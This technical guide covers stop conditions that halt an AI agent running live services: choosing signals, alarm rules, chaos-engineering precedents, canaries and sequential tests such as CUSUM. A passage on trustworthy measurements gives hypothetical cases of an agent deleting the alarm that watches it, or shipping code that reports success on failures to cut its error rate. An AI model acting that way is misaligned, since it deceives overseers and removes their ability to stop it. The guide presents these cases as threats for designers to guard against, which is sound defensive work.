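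To choose signals, a team can start with the systems the agent can change, which it already listed when sorting the agent's actions, and then add the systems that depend on those. Traces, which record a request's path from service to service, can show most of these dependencies. Cai and colleagues followed dependencies for three steps, because effects further away made up less than 2% of the degradation in their pilot study.

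Traces can miss a billing job that runs once a month, and they miss services that nobody has set up to record traces. Cai and colleagues' method assumes a complete map, and they warn that a fast-changing system may not have one. Services can also affect each other without exchanging requests, for example when two of them compete for the same processor. *ARBITER* (Habibi and Leon-Garcia, 2026) therefore adds links between programs that share a machine.

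The map also helps a team decide where to measure. In one of Habibi and Leon-Garcia's experiments, the fault was in the service that assembles users' home timelines, but the slow responses appeared at the frontend, where users' requests arrive. Their system needed traces to find the service to repair. A tripwire can often cover many internal services by measuring at the frontend, because it doesn't have to locate the fault.

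The last step is to look for systems on the list that have no useful metric. Suppose the checkout's database also serves refunds, which have a measured error rate, and a nightly warehouse report, which nobody measures. The team can add a metric, such as the number of rows in the finished report, or remove the agent's access to the settings that affect the report. Removing access may be better, because a metric that updates once a night is too slow to protect the report from an agent that works all day.

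Gaps like this are common even in well-monitored companies. *Detection Is Better Than Cure* (Ganatra, Parayil and colleagues, 2023) studied 579 monitoring fixes that Microsoft's teams made after incidents in 2022. In 40% of cases the data existed but no monitor used it, and in 18% the data itself was missing or inadequate. Almost half of the new monitors covered behaviour specific to one service, which a standard list of signals would not include. Monitors caught 96.7% of all incidents, so these percentages describe the kinds of gaps found, not how often monitoring fails. But incidents that customers reported took about 10.7 times as long to detect as those that monitors reported. Services with more dependencies also needed more monitoring fixes, which is a reason to give an agent access to fewer systems.

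### Combining the signals

Once a team has several signals, it has to decide how many must look bad before the agent stops. Suppose three signals each catch 80% of the agent's mistakes, and each fires wrongly on 1% of days. If they are independent, the rule makes a large difference:

| Rule | Mistakes caught | Days with a false trip |
|---|---|---|
| Any one fires | 99.2% | 1 in 34 |
| Two of the three agree | 89.6% | 1 in about 3,400 |
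| All three agree | 51.2% | 1 in 1,000,000 |

A two-out-of-three rule trips falsely more often than the table suggests, because real signals are not independent. A sale that doubles the shop's traffic, for example, can raise latency and saturation together. Some mistakes also show up in only one signal. When the agent cut off half the customers, the other signals improved, so a rule that required agreement would never have fired. Such a rule is also slower, because it has to wait for the slower signal.

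According to Google, a service has at least decent coverage if any one of the golden signals can page an engineer. AWS takes the same approach in its fault-injection tool, where a team can list several alarms and any of them stops the experiment. Cai and colleagues count a service as degraded if either its latency or its error rate rises too far, but as healthy only when both have been acceptable for three checks in a row, ten seconds apart. These rules would suit a tripwire well, because restarting an agent late usually only delays its work.

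A weighted score adds the signals together, so several small problems can trigger a stop even if none is serious alone. Cai and colleagues calculate such a score in a simulation before each action, weighting each affected service by its traffic. Weighting by traffic can understate serious harm to a little-used service. If refunds get 1% as much traffic as the busiest service, a complete failure of refunds adds no more to the score than degrading the busiest service for 1% of the time. Scores are also hard to check during an incident, and Google recommends rules that are as simple and predictable as possible.

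For most agents, it is sensible to let any one of a few direct measures of harm, such as failed requests or missing orders, trigger a halt. A halt based on machine metrics can require more than one of them to be bad. Alternatively, a single bad machine metric can put the agent on hold, letting it read data but not make new changes until someone has investigated.

### Keeping the measurements trustworthy

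Every reading should carry the time it was taken, and the stop condition should treat any reading older than a set age as missing. Otherwise, a frozen feed can make a damaged service look healthy indefinitely.

An alarm needs a rule for missing data. *Configuring how CloudWatch alarms treat missing data* describes four options in CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service. An alarm can count a gap as good, count it as bad, keep its current state, or report insufficient data. The last is the default, which is risky for an alarm meant to stop an agent, because an alarm in that state hasn't fired. AWS suggests counting gaps as bad when an alarm triggers a rollback and its metric normally reports continuously.

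Some metrics produce data only when something goes wrong. For those, AWS re:Post's *Understanding CloudWatch Alarm Evaluation* recommends treating missing data as good. An error counter of this type is a poor trigger for stopping an agent, because missing data can mean either that there were no errors or that the service is down. It is better to have the service report a zero for every interval without errors.

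Even with gaps counted as bad, an alarm can be slow. In one of AWS's examples, readings come every five minutes and three bad ones trigger the alarm. CloudWatch looks back over five readings and uses real data where it can, so after the service stops reporting, the last good readings keep the alarm from firing until the fifth gap. That takes 25 minutes, enough for the checkout agent to take 150 more actions. The problem is worse for alarms that follow a changing group of servers. If one server's data disappears from the query, CloudWatch marks that server as OK, however the alarm is set to treat gaps. An agent that deletes a server could clear that server's alarm.

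A gap in the data is weaker evidence of damage than a bad reading, because monitoring systems can also fail. Pausing new actions is a reasonable first response to a short gap. If the data doesn't come back within a minute or two, the tripwire should halt the agent.

The agent must also be unable to change the stored data, the alarms or the thresholds. It could do so without intending to avoid oversight. An agent that tidies up noisy alerts might delete the one that monitors it, and the "terraform destroy" command that removed Grigorev's database would also have removed any alarms in the same state file. Papapanagiotou and colleagues say agents should have their own identities, separate from those of human users, and only the permissions they need. An agent can then be denied access to the alarms without locking out the engineers who maintain them. The alarms should also run on separate infrastructure.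 AWS's *Operational recovery and consumption monitoring* warns against keeping emergency procedures for bypassing the agent infrastructure in systems that depend on it, and a tripwire can have the same weakness.

Permissions are not enough if the agent can deploy code, because it can change what the service reports. An agent told to reduce errors might make the checkout return an empty page with a success code whenever the database fails. The error rate would drop, even in the load balancer's count. The payment provider's record of completed orders would be more reliable, because the agent cannot edit it.

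### Signals for the checkout agent

The freshness figures below are targets that a team might set for the oldest data its tripwire will accept.

| Signal | Source | Freshness | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed requests, as a count and a rate | Load balancer | 5 seconds | Customers who cannot connect, and wrong answers with a success code |
| 99th-percentile latency of successful requests | Load balancer | 1 minute | Quick failures, and delays to fewer than 1% of requests |
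| Requests arriving | Load balancer | 5 seconds | Faults that leave customers able to connect |
| Database connections in use, as a share of the limit | Database | 10 seconds | Faults that have nothing to do with connections |
| Completed orders | Payment provider | 30 seconds | Small losses, and orders placed at the wrong price |
| A test order with a known price and delivery date | A program outside the shop's own systems | 1 minute | Faults in products or payment methods that the test does not use |

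## How chaos engineering stops its own experiments

Chaos engineering is the closest precedent for stopping an AI agent when live measurements show damage. Its software deliberately harms a live service, so it has to stop itself when customers suffer more than the engineers agreed to accept. Nearly all the evidence in this section comes from this software and from systems that release new code, with little from AI agents.

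Netflix started with Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down servers at random. Another tool, Latency Monkey, slowed services down, which Hochstein recalls as too dangerous in *What I’ve learned doing chaos at Netflix*. Early experiments also lacked good safeguards. In a talk published by the software company LaunchDarkly, Nora Jones, then a Netflix engineer, said the team would start an experiment, hope it went well and watch the graphs from a war room.

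### A ChAP experiment, step by step

Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues (2019), in *Automating chaos experiments in production*, describe the system that took over from the war room, the Chaos Automation Platform, or ChAP. Their main example involves the bookmarks service, which remembers where each viewer stopped watching. If it fails, viewers should lose their place but still be able to play videos. ChAP tests this as follows:

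1. An engineer picks the fault (every call to bookmarks fails) and the service to observe, which is the one that makes those calls. In the example, it runs on 180 servers.
2. ChAP builds two small copies of that service, each about 1% of its size, or two servers.
3. It starts a program that will count successful and failed video starts in two groups of users.
4. Netflix's gateway randomly puts 1% of active users in a treatment group and another 1% in a control group. It labels their requests, and the labels send each group to its own small cluster. The treatment group's labels also make the calls to bookmarks fail.
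5. ChAP compares the two groups while the experiment runs, and ends it early if the harm to customers is excessive.
6. At the end, ChAP withdraws the labels, deletes the clusters and passes the measurements to another program for a full statistical analysis.

ChAP compares the users exposed to the fault with a control group, rather than with the 98% of users who carry on as normal, because moving people to a new two-server cluster could itself cause errors. ChAP moves both groups, so those errors should show up in both, and the remaining difference comes from the fault.

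Step 5 needs fresher data than Netflix's main telemetry store can provide, since the newest figures there are typically five minutes old. ChAP therefore uses a separate stream that reports video starts every second, with a delay of only seconds. According to Hochstein's slides, the automatic stop takes under five minutes. The stopping rule is cruder than the final analysis, which is reasonable because it only has to limit harm.

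Keeping the groups small matters as much as having fast data. If the checkout agent's bad connection limit reached only 1% of customers, about one request would fail every two seconds, instead of 50 every second. Even with five-minute data, about 150 requests would fail before the halt, compared with about 15,000 if the limit reached every customer.

Evidence also builds up more slowly in a small group. The treatment group would need more than eight minutes to produce the 250 failures that the whole shop produces in five seconds. Fewer would be enough, because a healthy control group would have only one failure every 200 seconds. But completed orders would be an almost useless measure, because the group places about 30 orders a minute and a 5% loss is one or two of them.

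### ChAP's other limits

Several rules limit ChAP's experiments. Experiments run only on weekdays from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m., when engineers are at work. Together, the experiments running at any moment can affect at most 5% of traffic in any of Netflix's three regions. None can run during a failover, when Netflix moves traffic out of a troubled region, because the move invalidates ChAP's assumptions about request volumes. Jones adds that ChAP will not rerun a failed experiment until a person has marked the problem as resolved.

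ChAP also avoids experiments that are likely to cause harm. A companion program called Monocle generates many of ChAP's experiments automatically and rejects any that would break a service that has no fallback or is already known to affect video starts. The automatic stop therefore has to handle only unexpected harm.

The traffic limit is easy to apply to agents, but it has to cover all of them together, because five agents that can each affect 5% of customers could affect 25% in total. Restricting agents to business hours is harder, because companies may want them for work that comes up at night. A team could let an agent investigate at night and make its changes in the morning, but then the agent couldn't fix a 2 a.m. outage until morning.

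Every protection adds software that can fail. Hochstein shows an error log in which Netflix's fault-injection library crashed while checking whether to inject a fault. Every application at Netflix loaded that library, so Hochstein advises testing such code very thoroughly. The same advice applies to a tripwire that every agent action has to pass through.

### Noisy errors and invisible customers

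Error counts were so noisy that Netflix's engineers, who had expected them to be a reliable signal, had to raise the automatic stop's error threshold substantially. Basiri and colleagues don't give the old or new value. Because errors are rare, a small chance imbalance in how users are assigned to groups can produce a large difference between the groups' error counts. A single device that keeps retrying and failing can also create a false signal.

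In the checkout example, a group of 1% of customers sends 10 requests a second. If one customer's broken phone adds a failing request every second, the group's error rate rises to about 9%, nearly twice the rate the connection-limit mistake would cause. These errors would seem to be the agent's fault if the phone were in the treatment group, and could hide real damage if it were in the control group. A per-user measure, like the one Google uses for Gmail, would count the phone as one customer among many.

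Successful video starts are a steadier measure, but they can hide faults that affect small groups. If a fault stops all viewers with a certain brand of television from watching, and they make up 0.1% of the audience, total starts drop by 0.1%, which is easy to miss amid ordinary variation. Error counts are more likely to reveal the problem, but Netflix had just made its error threshold less sensitive. The company could have included more owners of rare devices in its experiments, but was reluctant to expose more of them to faults.

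An experiment that reveals no problem can also mislead. Netflix once made a service return errors and found that the rest of the system coped. It later had an incident in which none of that service's servers appeared in the directory that other programs use to find them, a kind of failure the experiment had not reproduced. When an experiment appeared to reveal a weakness, an engineer often spent a long time confirming that it was real before telling the service's owners.

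### Stop conditions and the safety lever at AWS

AWS offers its customers a more general tool, the AWS Fault Injection Service (FIS). The customer defines the system's steady state, meaning how it behaves when it works well, and creates an alarm for when performance becomes unacceptable. The customer then sets that alarm as a stop condition for the experiment. If the alarm fires, FIS stops the experiment, and no one can resume it.

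The ban on resuming would suit agents, because an agent halted mid-job has a plan based on how the system looked before the damage, and continuing with that plan could make things worse. Starting a new run forces the agent to look at the system again.

FIS also lets customers set the stop condition to "none". One of AWS's sample experiments, which moves traffic away from a data-centre zone, does this. The platform should not start an agent with write access unless a stop condition is set, because a team in a hurry will leave it out if it is optional.

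AWS (2024) added a "safety lever" to its Fault Injection Service (FIS) in September 2024. The lever stops every running experiment and blocks new ones until a person releases it. Customers can use it when an alarm fires, or before a sale or product launch. Each account has one lever per region, which is off by default. Some experiments may still be running while the lever's status is "engaging", but none are once it is "engaged", and FIS cancels any started after that.

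A company with many agents needs a similar lever, because halting one agent does little if a scheduler gives the same task to another a minute later. The lever should also distinguish between "engaging" and "engaged", since an engineer who has ordered a halt needs to know whether every agent has stopped. If the agents work in several regions, someone has to pull the lever in each region unless a single lever covers them all.

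### Separating the agent's damage from other trouble

Services get worse for many reasons unrelated to an agent, and a control group helps to separate those from the agent's effects. Google's engineers use the same method, called canarying, to release software. They give the new version to a small part of the service, the canary, and compare it with the rest.

Suppose the checkout agent's change applies to 1% of customers, and another 1% form the control group:

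| What happens | Error rate, treatment | Error rate, control |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's change breaks the checkout | 5% | 0.05% |
| The payment provider has an outage | 3% | 3% |
| Both | about 8% | 3% |
| The agent's change locks a table in the shared database | 5% | 5% |

In the first three rows, the difference between the groups correctly shows whether the agent caused the damage. In the last row, the agent harms both groups equally because they use the same database, so the comparison wrongly suggests that the agent did no harm. Google's *Canarying Releases* warns of this problem and recommends also using absolute measures, such as the service level objective. A stop condition can fire either when the treatment group does much worse than the control group or when a measurement of the whole service passes a fixed limit.

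The monitoring system has to record the two groups separately, because the error rate for the whole shop may rise only slightly. In the table's first row, it rises from 0.05% to 0.1%. The measurement period also has to fit the length of the trial. In Google's example, engineers judge a 30-minute canary by errors per hour. That figure can include errors from an unrelated fault shortly before the canary began, which can make the new version look bad.

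Meta has a newer system that deals directly with shared services. *FIRE* (Nadgowda, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which unreleased code processes recorded requests while some of its calls go to live services. In one failure, modified code for ranking recommendations sent malformed data to a shared prediction service. The affected machines couldn't serve any requests until someone restarted them.

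Meta uses two kinds of detector to watch for such harm. Health detectors check whether a shared service is getting worse, but not why. Attributed detectors search the service's error records for requests that came from a particular experiment. Over three months, the monitors cancelled about 5% of one service's experiments, and health detectors triggered about 81% of those cancellations. Meta is evidently willing to stop an experiment that may not have caused the problem, and one disturbance can end several experiments at once.

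This approach is sensible for most agents. Attribution becomes more important afterwards, when engineers have to decide whether to undo the agent's changes or look for another cause. It will be much easier if every request and change carries the agent's identity. Even then, attribution can get weaker further down the chain of services, as Meta's does beyond the service that the experiment calls directly.

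In a separate 16-day period, the median time from a detector's first sign of trouble to the end of the experiment was 62 seconds for health detectors and 121 seconds for attributed detectors, not counting the delay before the first sign. This is far too slow for a malformed request that disables a machine at once, so Meta sends some experimental traffic to a single designated group of machines. An agent's tripwire would need a similar limit on how many systems the agent can affect, to contain damage that occurs before the first reading.

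### When a control group is impossible

If each server has its own connection limit, the checkout agent can change it on two servers and leave the rest unchanged as a control group. If the limit is set on the database, the new value reaches every server at once, so there can be no control group. Deleting a shared table also affects every server at once.

Global configuration changes have this problem on a much larger scale. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had two major outages in late 2025. The outage on 18 November lasted about two hours and ten minutes, and the one on 5 December affected 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes. Both began with a configuration change that went to data centres in hundreds of cities within seconds, according to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025). Cloudflare already released new software gradually, starting with its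 own employees and then free customers, but not configuration changes. Agents that operate services often change configuration, so a company that uses them can easily have the same gap.

A staged rollout is the best substitute for a permanent control group. The customers who have not yet received the change serve as a temporary control group. In 2026 Cloudflare finished Snapstone, a system that releases configuration in stages, monitors network health and automatically rolls back a bad change. It updates the least critical segments first and the most critical ones more slowly. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), a study of chaos engineering in software teams, likewise advises making experiments more complex step by step.

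Suppose the checkout agent's change goes to 1% of customers for a minute, then 10% for a minute, then everyone. About 30 extra requests fail if the halt comes after the first minute, and about 330 if it comes after the second. If everyone had received the change at once, 2,970 extra requests would have failed in the first minute. But a fault that depends on heavy load may not appear until the last stage. Google similarly notes that a release in a quiet hour is unlikely to reveal performance problems.

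Releasing changes in stages also takes time. *Aegis* (Yan, Hsieh and colleagues, 2022) describes a fix that Azure, Microsoft's cloud division, might release to 46 regions in five batches, waiting six to eight hours after each before starting the next. The waits alone add up to at least a day. An agent that acts every 10 seconds cannot wait that long for every change, so a team has to choose which settings to change in stages.

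If the change has to reach everyone at once, the remaining option is to compare the service before and after the change. Google considers this risky because time is one of the biggest causes of change in any metric. If an agent makes a harmless change just before the evening rush, that change appears to have caused the rise in latency that follows.

Checking for faults from before a change can prevent some cases of wrongly blaming that change. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes how Microsoft decides which of more than 300 daily rollouts caused a fault. Each fault counts as a vote for blaming any change made earlier on the same machine and against blaming any change made later. The system gives recent changes more weight and checks whether the faults are concentrated on machines that received the change. In one case, faults appeared on more than 200 clusters before and after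 an operating system update. Anyone who looked only at the period after the update could have blamed it, but the cause was defective firmware.

Over eight months, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in updates to the machines that host customers' software, and about one in 13 of its alarms was false. No bad rollout caused a high-impact outage on those machines. Gandalf could still attribute damage to the wrong change when the damage appeared late. One faulty update deleted an important folder without causing immediate errors. When a customer's later update touched that folder and failed, Gandalf attributed the failure to the customer's update. An agent that makes hundreds of changes a day gives such a system many more chances to identify the wrong change.

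People also disputed Gandalf's correct decisions. In one case, it stopped a rollout because of faults in another component. The team behind the update said from experience that the faults were unrelated, and its release manager overrode the stop. Gandalf stopped the rollout again at the next stage. This time the team investigated and found that its update had caused the faults.

It is harder to tell which change caused a fault when there are fewer places to compare. Azure has millions of machines but only around 50 public regions, and some of its services can only be updated a whole region, zone or cluster at a time. Yan and colleagues built a system for those services that connects faults in one component with changes in another. Its precision and recall were around 80%, so about one in five of the changes it flagged was harmless, and it missed about one in five of the harmful ones. They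 also note that almost every spike in faults comes just after some change, so timing alone is very weak evidence.

Pausing other changes makes any of these comparisons easier. Google strongly advises running only one canary at a time. At Azure's scale, nobody could pause all other changes while an agent works, since Li and colleagues found that about 45% of clusters received more than one deployment a day. A team can freeze the few systems that the agent can affect, but it also has to slow the agent down. If each change needs a minute of observation and the agent acts every 10 seconds, six changes overlap. The tripwire can still halt the agent, but the team won't know which of the six changes to undo.

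### Where agents differ from chaos experiments

A chaos tool can undo some of the faults it injects because it has a record of them. When ChAP stops an experiment, it withdraws the labels and the calls to bookmarks work again. Jones says customers experience this as a blip. FIS can pair a fault with an action that restores the target, and AWS's *Stop an experiment* explains that any unfinished restoring actions run before the experiment ends. Other faults are irreversible; for example, FIS cannot recover a server that it has terminated.

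Halting an agent does not repair the system in this way, so the checkout's connection limit stays where the agent left it. No one can list the possible damage in advance either, because the agent chooses its actions as it goes. Nadgowda and colleagues call ChAP the closest published analogue to their own safeguards, but they point out the same difference, that a chaos experiment specifies its fault while untested code can fail in many more ways.

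An AWS technique could narrow this gap. When FIS moves traffic away from a data-centre zone, AWS sets the move to expire after one minute so that it can quickly reverse the change if something unexpected happens. An agent's changes to settings could expire in the same way unless the platform kept renewing them. A halt would stop the renewals, and the old connection limit would return within a minute. This works for settings and traffic routes but not for deletions, which an expiry cannot undo.

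A chaos experiment also begins with a healthy service, and engineers can postpone it if anything looks wrong. Many agents that operate services, however, are meant to repair something that has already failed. ChAP's rule against experiments during a failover would stop a repair agent from acting when it was needed.

Repair agents need some kind of limit. In *SREGym* (2026), a benchmark of realistic service failures, agents fixed between 40.4% and 78.5% of the problems, depending on the agent and the model. The models included Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which newer ones have since replaced. Overlapping faults make the job harder, and in *SRE-Marathon*, which tests them, the best agent scored 41.3 out of 100.

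Failed repairs can also add new damage. When Cai and colleagues made the safety check before each repair stricter, the share of repairs that did harm fell from 12% to under 2%. However, the rate of successful recoveries also fell, from 94% to 65%, and the share of cases sent to a person rose from 5% to 80%. With a looser check, more faults get fixed without waiting for a person, but the tripwire has to catch more harmful repairs.

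An ordinary stop condition would not work here. If 20% of checkout requests are already failing, a 1% limit stops the agent before it has done anything. The condition has to test whether the service has become worse since the agent started. It may also need to allow for a brief drop in performance, because restarting a server takes it out of service for a while. Meta's monitors already ignore readings during a warm-up period, but this would also hide any real damage a repair does in that time.

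The original fault may also get worse while the agent is working. For example, a memory leak could push the checkout's error rate from 20% to 30%. A rule that compares error rates before and after the agent starts would halt the agent, even though the leak caused the rise. If the fault and the repair affect each server separately, the agent could leave 1% of the servers unrepaired for comparison. If their error rate also reaches 30%, the repair has failed but probably did not cause the rise.

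That comparison leaves some customers without the repair. At a 20% error rate, withholding a working fix from 1% of the checkout's traffic results in two failed requests a second, or 120 a minute. A false trip causes many more failures because it halts the agent while the original fault is still there. The whole checkout then fails 200 requests a second, or 12,000 a minute.

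## Setting the threshold

A tripwire with a tighter threshold halts the agent sooner after damage begins, which limits the harm, but it also halts the agent more often when nothing is wrong. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, a survey by Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) of ways to spot a change in a stream of data, gives an example in which the average of a noisy signal rises slightly after 500 readings. With the threshold at 2, the alarm goes off 60 readings after the rise. Lowering the threshold to 1 would catch the rise much sooner but would also cause a false alarm at reading 112.

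Better methods detect damage sooner at the same rate of false trips. The methods below come from quality control, service monitoring and online experiments, and very little of the evidence for them involves AI agents.

### The price of checking often

A tripwire that checks once a minute makes 1,440 checks a day. If each check has a 1% chance of a false trip, the tripwire will halt the agent about 14 times a day on a healthy system. To reduce that to once a year, the chance at each check has to be about 1 in 526,000, or about 1 in 6.3 million if the tripwire checks every five seconds.

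This mistake is easy to build into software. SNAGLINE, an open-source program that monitors an agent's own steps for loops, errors and slow tool calls, can derive its thresholds from a healthy run. By default, it allows a 0.1% chance of a false alarm per evaluation. An agent that acts every 10 seconds takes 8,640 steps a day, so one evaluation per step could produce nearly nine false alarms daily.

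Ordinary statistical tests have the same weakness, because their error rates hold only if the test is run once. In *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) simulated 100 comparisons between two identical groups and ran two standard tests after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 per group. Each test was set to a 5% error rate, but one wrongly found a difference in 57 of the comparisons and the other in 64. The three worked at Netflix, where they had seen developers repeat such tests on live releases to try to catch faults early.

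### A fixed limit

The simplest stop condition halts the agent when the error rate stays above a set value for several readings in a row. If each one-minute reading has an independent 1% chance of being bad on a healthy system, three bad readings in a row happen about once in two years. Waiting for three readings delays the stop by three minutes, during which the checkout agent takes 18 actions.

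Bad readings tend to cluster. If 1% of readings are bad and half of those are followed by another bad one, three in a row happen about twice a day.

Fresher data makes a fixed limit much more useful. In five seconds, the checkout gets about 5,000 requests, of which two or three normally fail. Suppose the tripwire fires when ten or more requests fail in each of two successive five-second readings. If failures are independent, a false trip happens about once every two years. The rule detects a rise to 1% failures in about ten seconds.

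The limit has to allow for the error rate in the worst normal hour. If 0.1% of requests fail every evening, the same rule trips falsely about every 85 minutes during those hours. Raising the limit from 10 failures to 20 solves this and adds almost no delay, because a 1% error rate produces about 50 failures per reading.

*Alerting on SLOs*, a chapter of Google's reliability workbook, advises against alerts that wait for a problem to last a set time. With a one-hour wait, a total outage takes as long to raise an alert as a slight breach, and by then it has used 140% of the month's error budget. A single good reading also restarts the wait. In Google's example, a service that fails completely for five minutes out of every ten never sets off an alert that needs ten bad minutes in a row. An agent could cause this pattern with a setting that makes servers crash and restart every few minutes. Requiring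 three bad readings out of the last five would avoid the problem.

Google accepts that very short waits can occasionally help filter out brief noise, and a tripwire's ten-second wait is short enough to count. Xie and colleagues note that judging each reading on its own gives the best chance of catching a change the moment it happens. However, this method is slow to catch small changes because it ignores earlier readings.

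### Burn-rate alerts

Google prefers to base alerts on the burn rate, which is how fast a service uses up its error budget. At a burn rate of 1, the service uses the whole budget by the end of the period. For the checkout, whose objective is 99.9% over 30 days, a burn rate of 1 means that 0.1% of requests fail. At a burn rate of 14.4, 1.44% of requests fail, and one hour uses 2% of the month's budget. Google suggests paging an engineer at that point.

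The alert compares the average error rate over the past hour with 1.44%. If the checkout was healthy before the agent's mistake, the results are:

| Requests failing | Time until the alert fires | Further actions by the agent | Extra failures by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 seconds | 5 | 50,000 |
| 5% | 17 minutes | about 100 | 50,000 |
| 1% | never | no limit | 34,200 every hour |

The alert fires once about 50,000 extra requests have failed within an hour, however quickly that happens. This is sensible for paging people, since a smaller problem may not be worth waking anyone for. It is a poor fit for an agent that can make 100 more changes before the alert fires, any of which could do further damage. Google also recommends a second alert, at a burn rate of 6 over six hours, which would catch the 1% failures after about three and a half hours, or 1,250 actions.

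Limits built to page people can therefore be too slow for agents. Halting an agent is usually less disruptive than waking an engineer, so a team can set a much lower limit for the agent. The first alert design in Google's chapter fires when the error rate over ten minutes reaches 0.1%. Google rejects it because it could send 144 alerts a day about a service that still meets its objective. On the checkout, it would fire after about 300 extra failures, which takes 6 seconds if 5% of requests fail and 32 seconds if 1% do. It would be a reasonable trigger for stopping an agent, as long as the healthy error rate stays well below 0.1%.

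Google's final design adds a second, shorter window, so that the alert fires only if the burn rate has also been too high over the past five minutes. Google added it so that the alert would stop soon after the errors do. The short window also prevents a tripwire from halting an agent over an outage that ended half an hour before the agent started work.

Burn rates work badly for some services. If the objective is only 90%, 144% of requests would have to fail to reach the 14.4 limit, so the alert can never fire. If a service has a 99.9% objective and gets only ten requests an hour, one failure uses 14% of its monthly budget and sets off the alert at once. Google suggests adding artificial requests to such a service or monitoring several small services as a group. However, successful artificial requests can hide real customers' failures, and a group can look healthy while one of its services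 is down.

### Cumulative sums

A cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, keeps a running score of the evidence for damage. After each request, it updates the score S:

**S = max(0, S + log-likelihood ratio of the request)**

The tripwire fires when S reaches a threshold, h. The log-likelihood ratio compares how probable a result is on a damaged service with how probable it is on a healthy one. Suppose the team wants to catch a rise in the failure rate from 0.05% to 1%. A failure is 20 times as likely on the damaged service, and the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.0, so each failure adds 3.0 to S. A success is slightly less likely on the damaged service, so each success subtracts about 0.0096.

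On a healthy checkout, about 314 successes, or a third of a second's traffic, cancel out one failure, so S keeps returning to zero. When 1% of requests fail, each request raises S by about 0.0205 on average. Without the floor at zero, hours of healthy traffic would push S far below zero, and new damage would have to reverse that whole drop before the tripwire could fire.

The threshold, h, depends on how many false trips the team will accept. If h is the natural logarithm of N, false trips are on average at least N requests apart. At 1,000 requests a second, a system receives about 31.5 billion requests a year, so setting h to about 24.2 keeps false trips at least a year apart on average. Dividing 24.2 by 0.0205 gives a delay of about 1,200 requests, or 1.2 seconds. At one request a second, the same one-year average needs an h of about 17.3, and the delay is about 14 minutes.

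Xie and colleagues report that a slightly modified CUSUM has the shortest average delay in the worst case among all rules with the same average time between false alarms. The proof assumes that the team knows both error rates and that requests fail independently.

The table compares the rules so far on the busy checkout. The times do not include the age of the data.

| Rule | All requests fail | 5% fail | 1% fail |
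|---|---|---|---|
| Ten failures in each of two 5-second readings | about 10 seconds | about 10 seconds | about 10 seconds |
| Burn rate of 14.4 over an hour | 50 seconds | 17 minutes | never |
| Error rate of 0.1% over ten minutes | 0.3 seconds | 6 seconds | 32 seconds |
| CUSUM with h at 24.2 | 0.01 seconds | 0.2 seconds | 1.2 seconds |

If the data is already five seconds old, CUSUM detects the damage about one agent action sooner than the fixed limit does. It is more useful on services with little traffic, where five-second readings contain too few requests to judge. At one request a second, CUSUM detects a 5% failure rate in about two minutes, while the hourly burn-rate alert still takes 17.

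Reducing false trips also adds very little delay on a busy service. Raising h by 1 cuts the guaranteed rate of false trips by a factor of 2.7 and adds about 49 requests to the delay. Going from one false trip a year to one a century adds 0.2 seconds at 1,000 requests a second, but almost four minutes at one request a second.

The version of CUSUM above is tuned to detect a 1% failure rate. Its score tends to fall whenever fewer than 0.32% of requests fail, so it will usually miss damage that keeps failures below that level. It also depends on an accurate healthy failure rate. If the checkout's true healthy rate is 0.1% instead of 0.05%, the guaranteed time between false trips drops from a year to under three hours.

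Default settings also need checking. SNAGLINE runs a CUSUM on the latency of an agent's tool calls, with a threshold of 5 standard deviations and an allowance of half a standard deviation per call. If latencies were independent and normally distributed, these settings would give a false alarm about every 940 calls. An agent that makes a call every 10 seconds would trigger one every 2.6 hours, or about 65 in each of the week-long runs the program is meant for.

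### Failures that come in bunches

The yearly guarantee fails badly when failures are correlated. Nine failures in quick succession are enough to take S from zero past 24.2. Suppose the checkout's ordinary failures come in bunches of ten, because a customer's app retries a failed request nine times within a fraction of a second. The error rate is still 0.05%, but a bunch arrives every 20 seconds on average, and each bunch trips the tripwire. Basiri and colleagues recount that Netflix raised the error threshold on its chaos experiments because of this kind of noise.

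Counting each customer's failures at most once a minute removes the clusters caused by retries, but it does not help when a brief database fault fails 100 different customers' requests at once. To handle such faults, a team can replay several months of telemetry from before the agent was deployed, count how often the rule would have fired, and raise h until that number is acceptable. The replay cannot confirm a rate of one false trip a year unless the records cover several years, but it will quickly reveal a rule that trips every day.

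*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) describes tests similar to CUSUM that guarantee a minimum average time between false alarms without assuming that observations are independent or follow a known distribution. The researchers tried one on the results of the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team, looking for a change from losing by more than a point per game on average to winning by more than a point. They assumed only that no game's margin would exceed 80 points, and set the test so that false alarms would be at least 1,000 games apart on average. It detected the team's improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned.

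These tests make weaker assumptions, but the data can still violate them. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), which applies related tests to the reliability of multi-agent systems, requires the chance of success to stay high enough given everything that has happened so far, not just on average. Bunched failures break this condition because after the first failed request in a bunch, the next one is almost certain to fail. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) includes a detector for data in which each result depends on the one before, which is closer to how retries behave.

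### Tests that allow constant checking

Companies that run online experiments also need to check their results early and often. In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of a product to random groups of users and compares the results. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) argues that experimenters are right to want to stop a test as soon as the data is clear, and proposes measures of evidence that remain valid whenever they check.

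The simplest test of this kind adds up the same scores as CUSUM, but it starts when the agent makes a change, and its total can fall below zero. It fires when the total reaches the natural logarithm of 1/α, where α is the largest acceptable chance of ever firing falsely. For α of 1%, the threshold is 4.6. If 1% of requests fail, the total reaches that threshold after about 225 requests. The 1% limit on false alarms holds even if the tripwire checks after every request forever.

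*ToolChain-CRC* (2026) proposes an alarm on this principle for agents that search for information and call tools. The alarm checks an estimate of risk after each step and can stop the agent, pass the case to a person or make the agent search again. The estimate covers the risk of a bad answer, not damage to a running service, but the guarantee has the same form.

That guarantee covers a single test. If the tripwire starts a new test with each of the checkout agent's 8,640 daily actions, a 1% limit on each test allows up to 86 false trips a day. To keep false trips to one a year, the threshold has to rise to about 15, which makes the delay about 730 requests, or 0.7 seconds.

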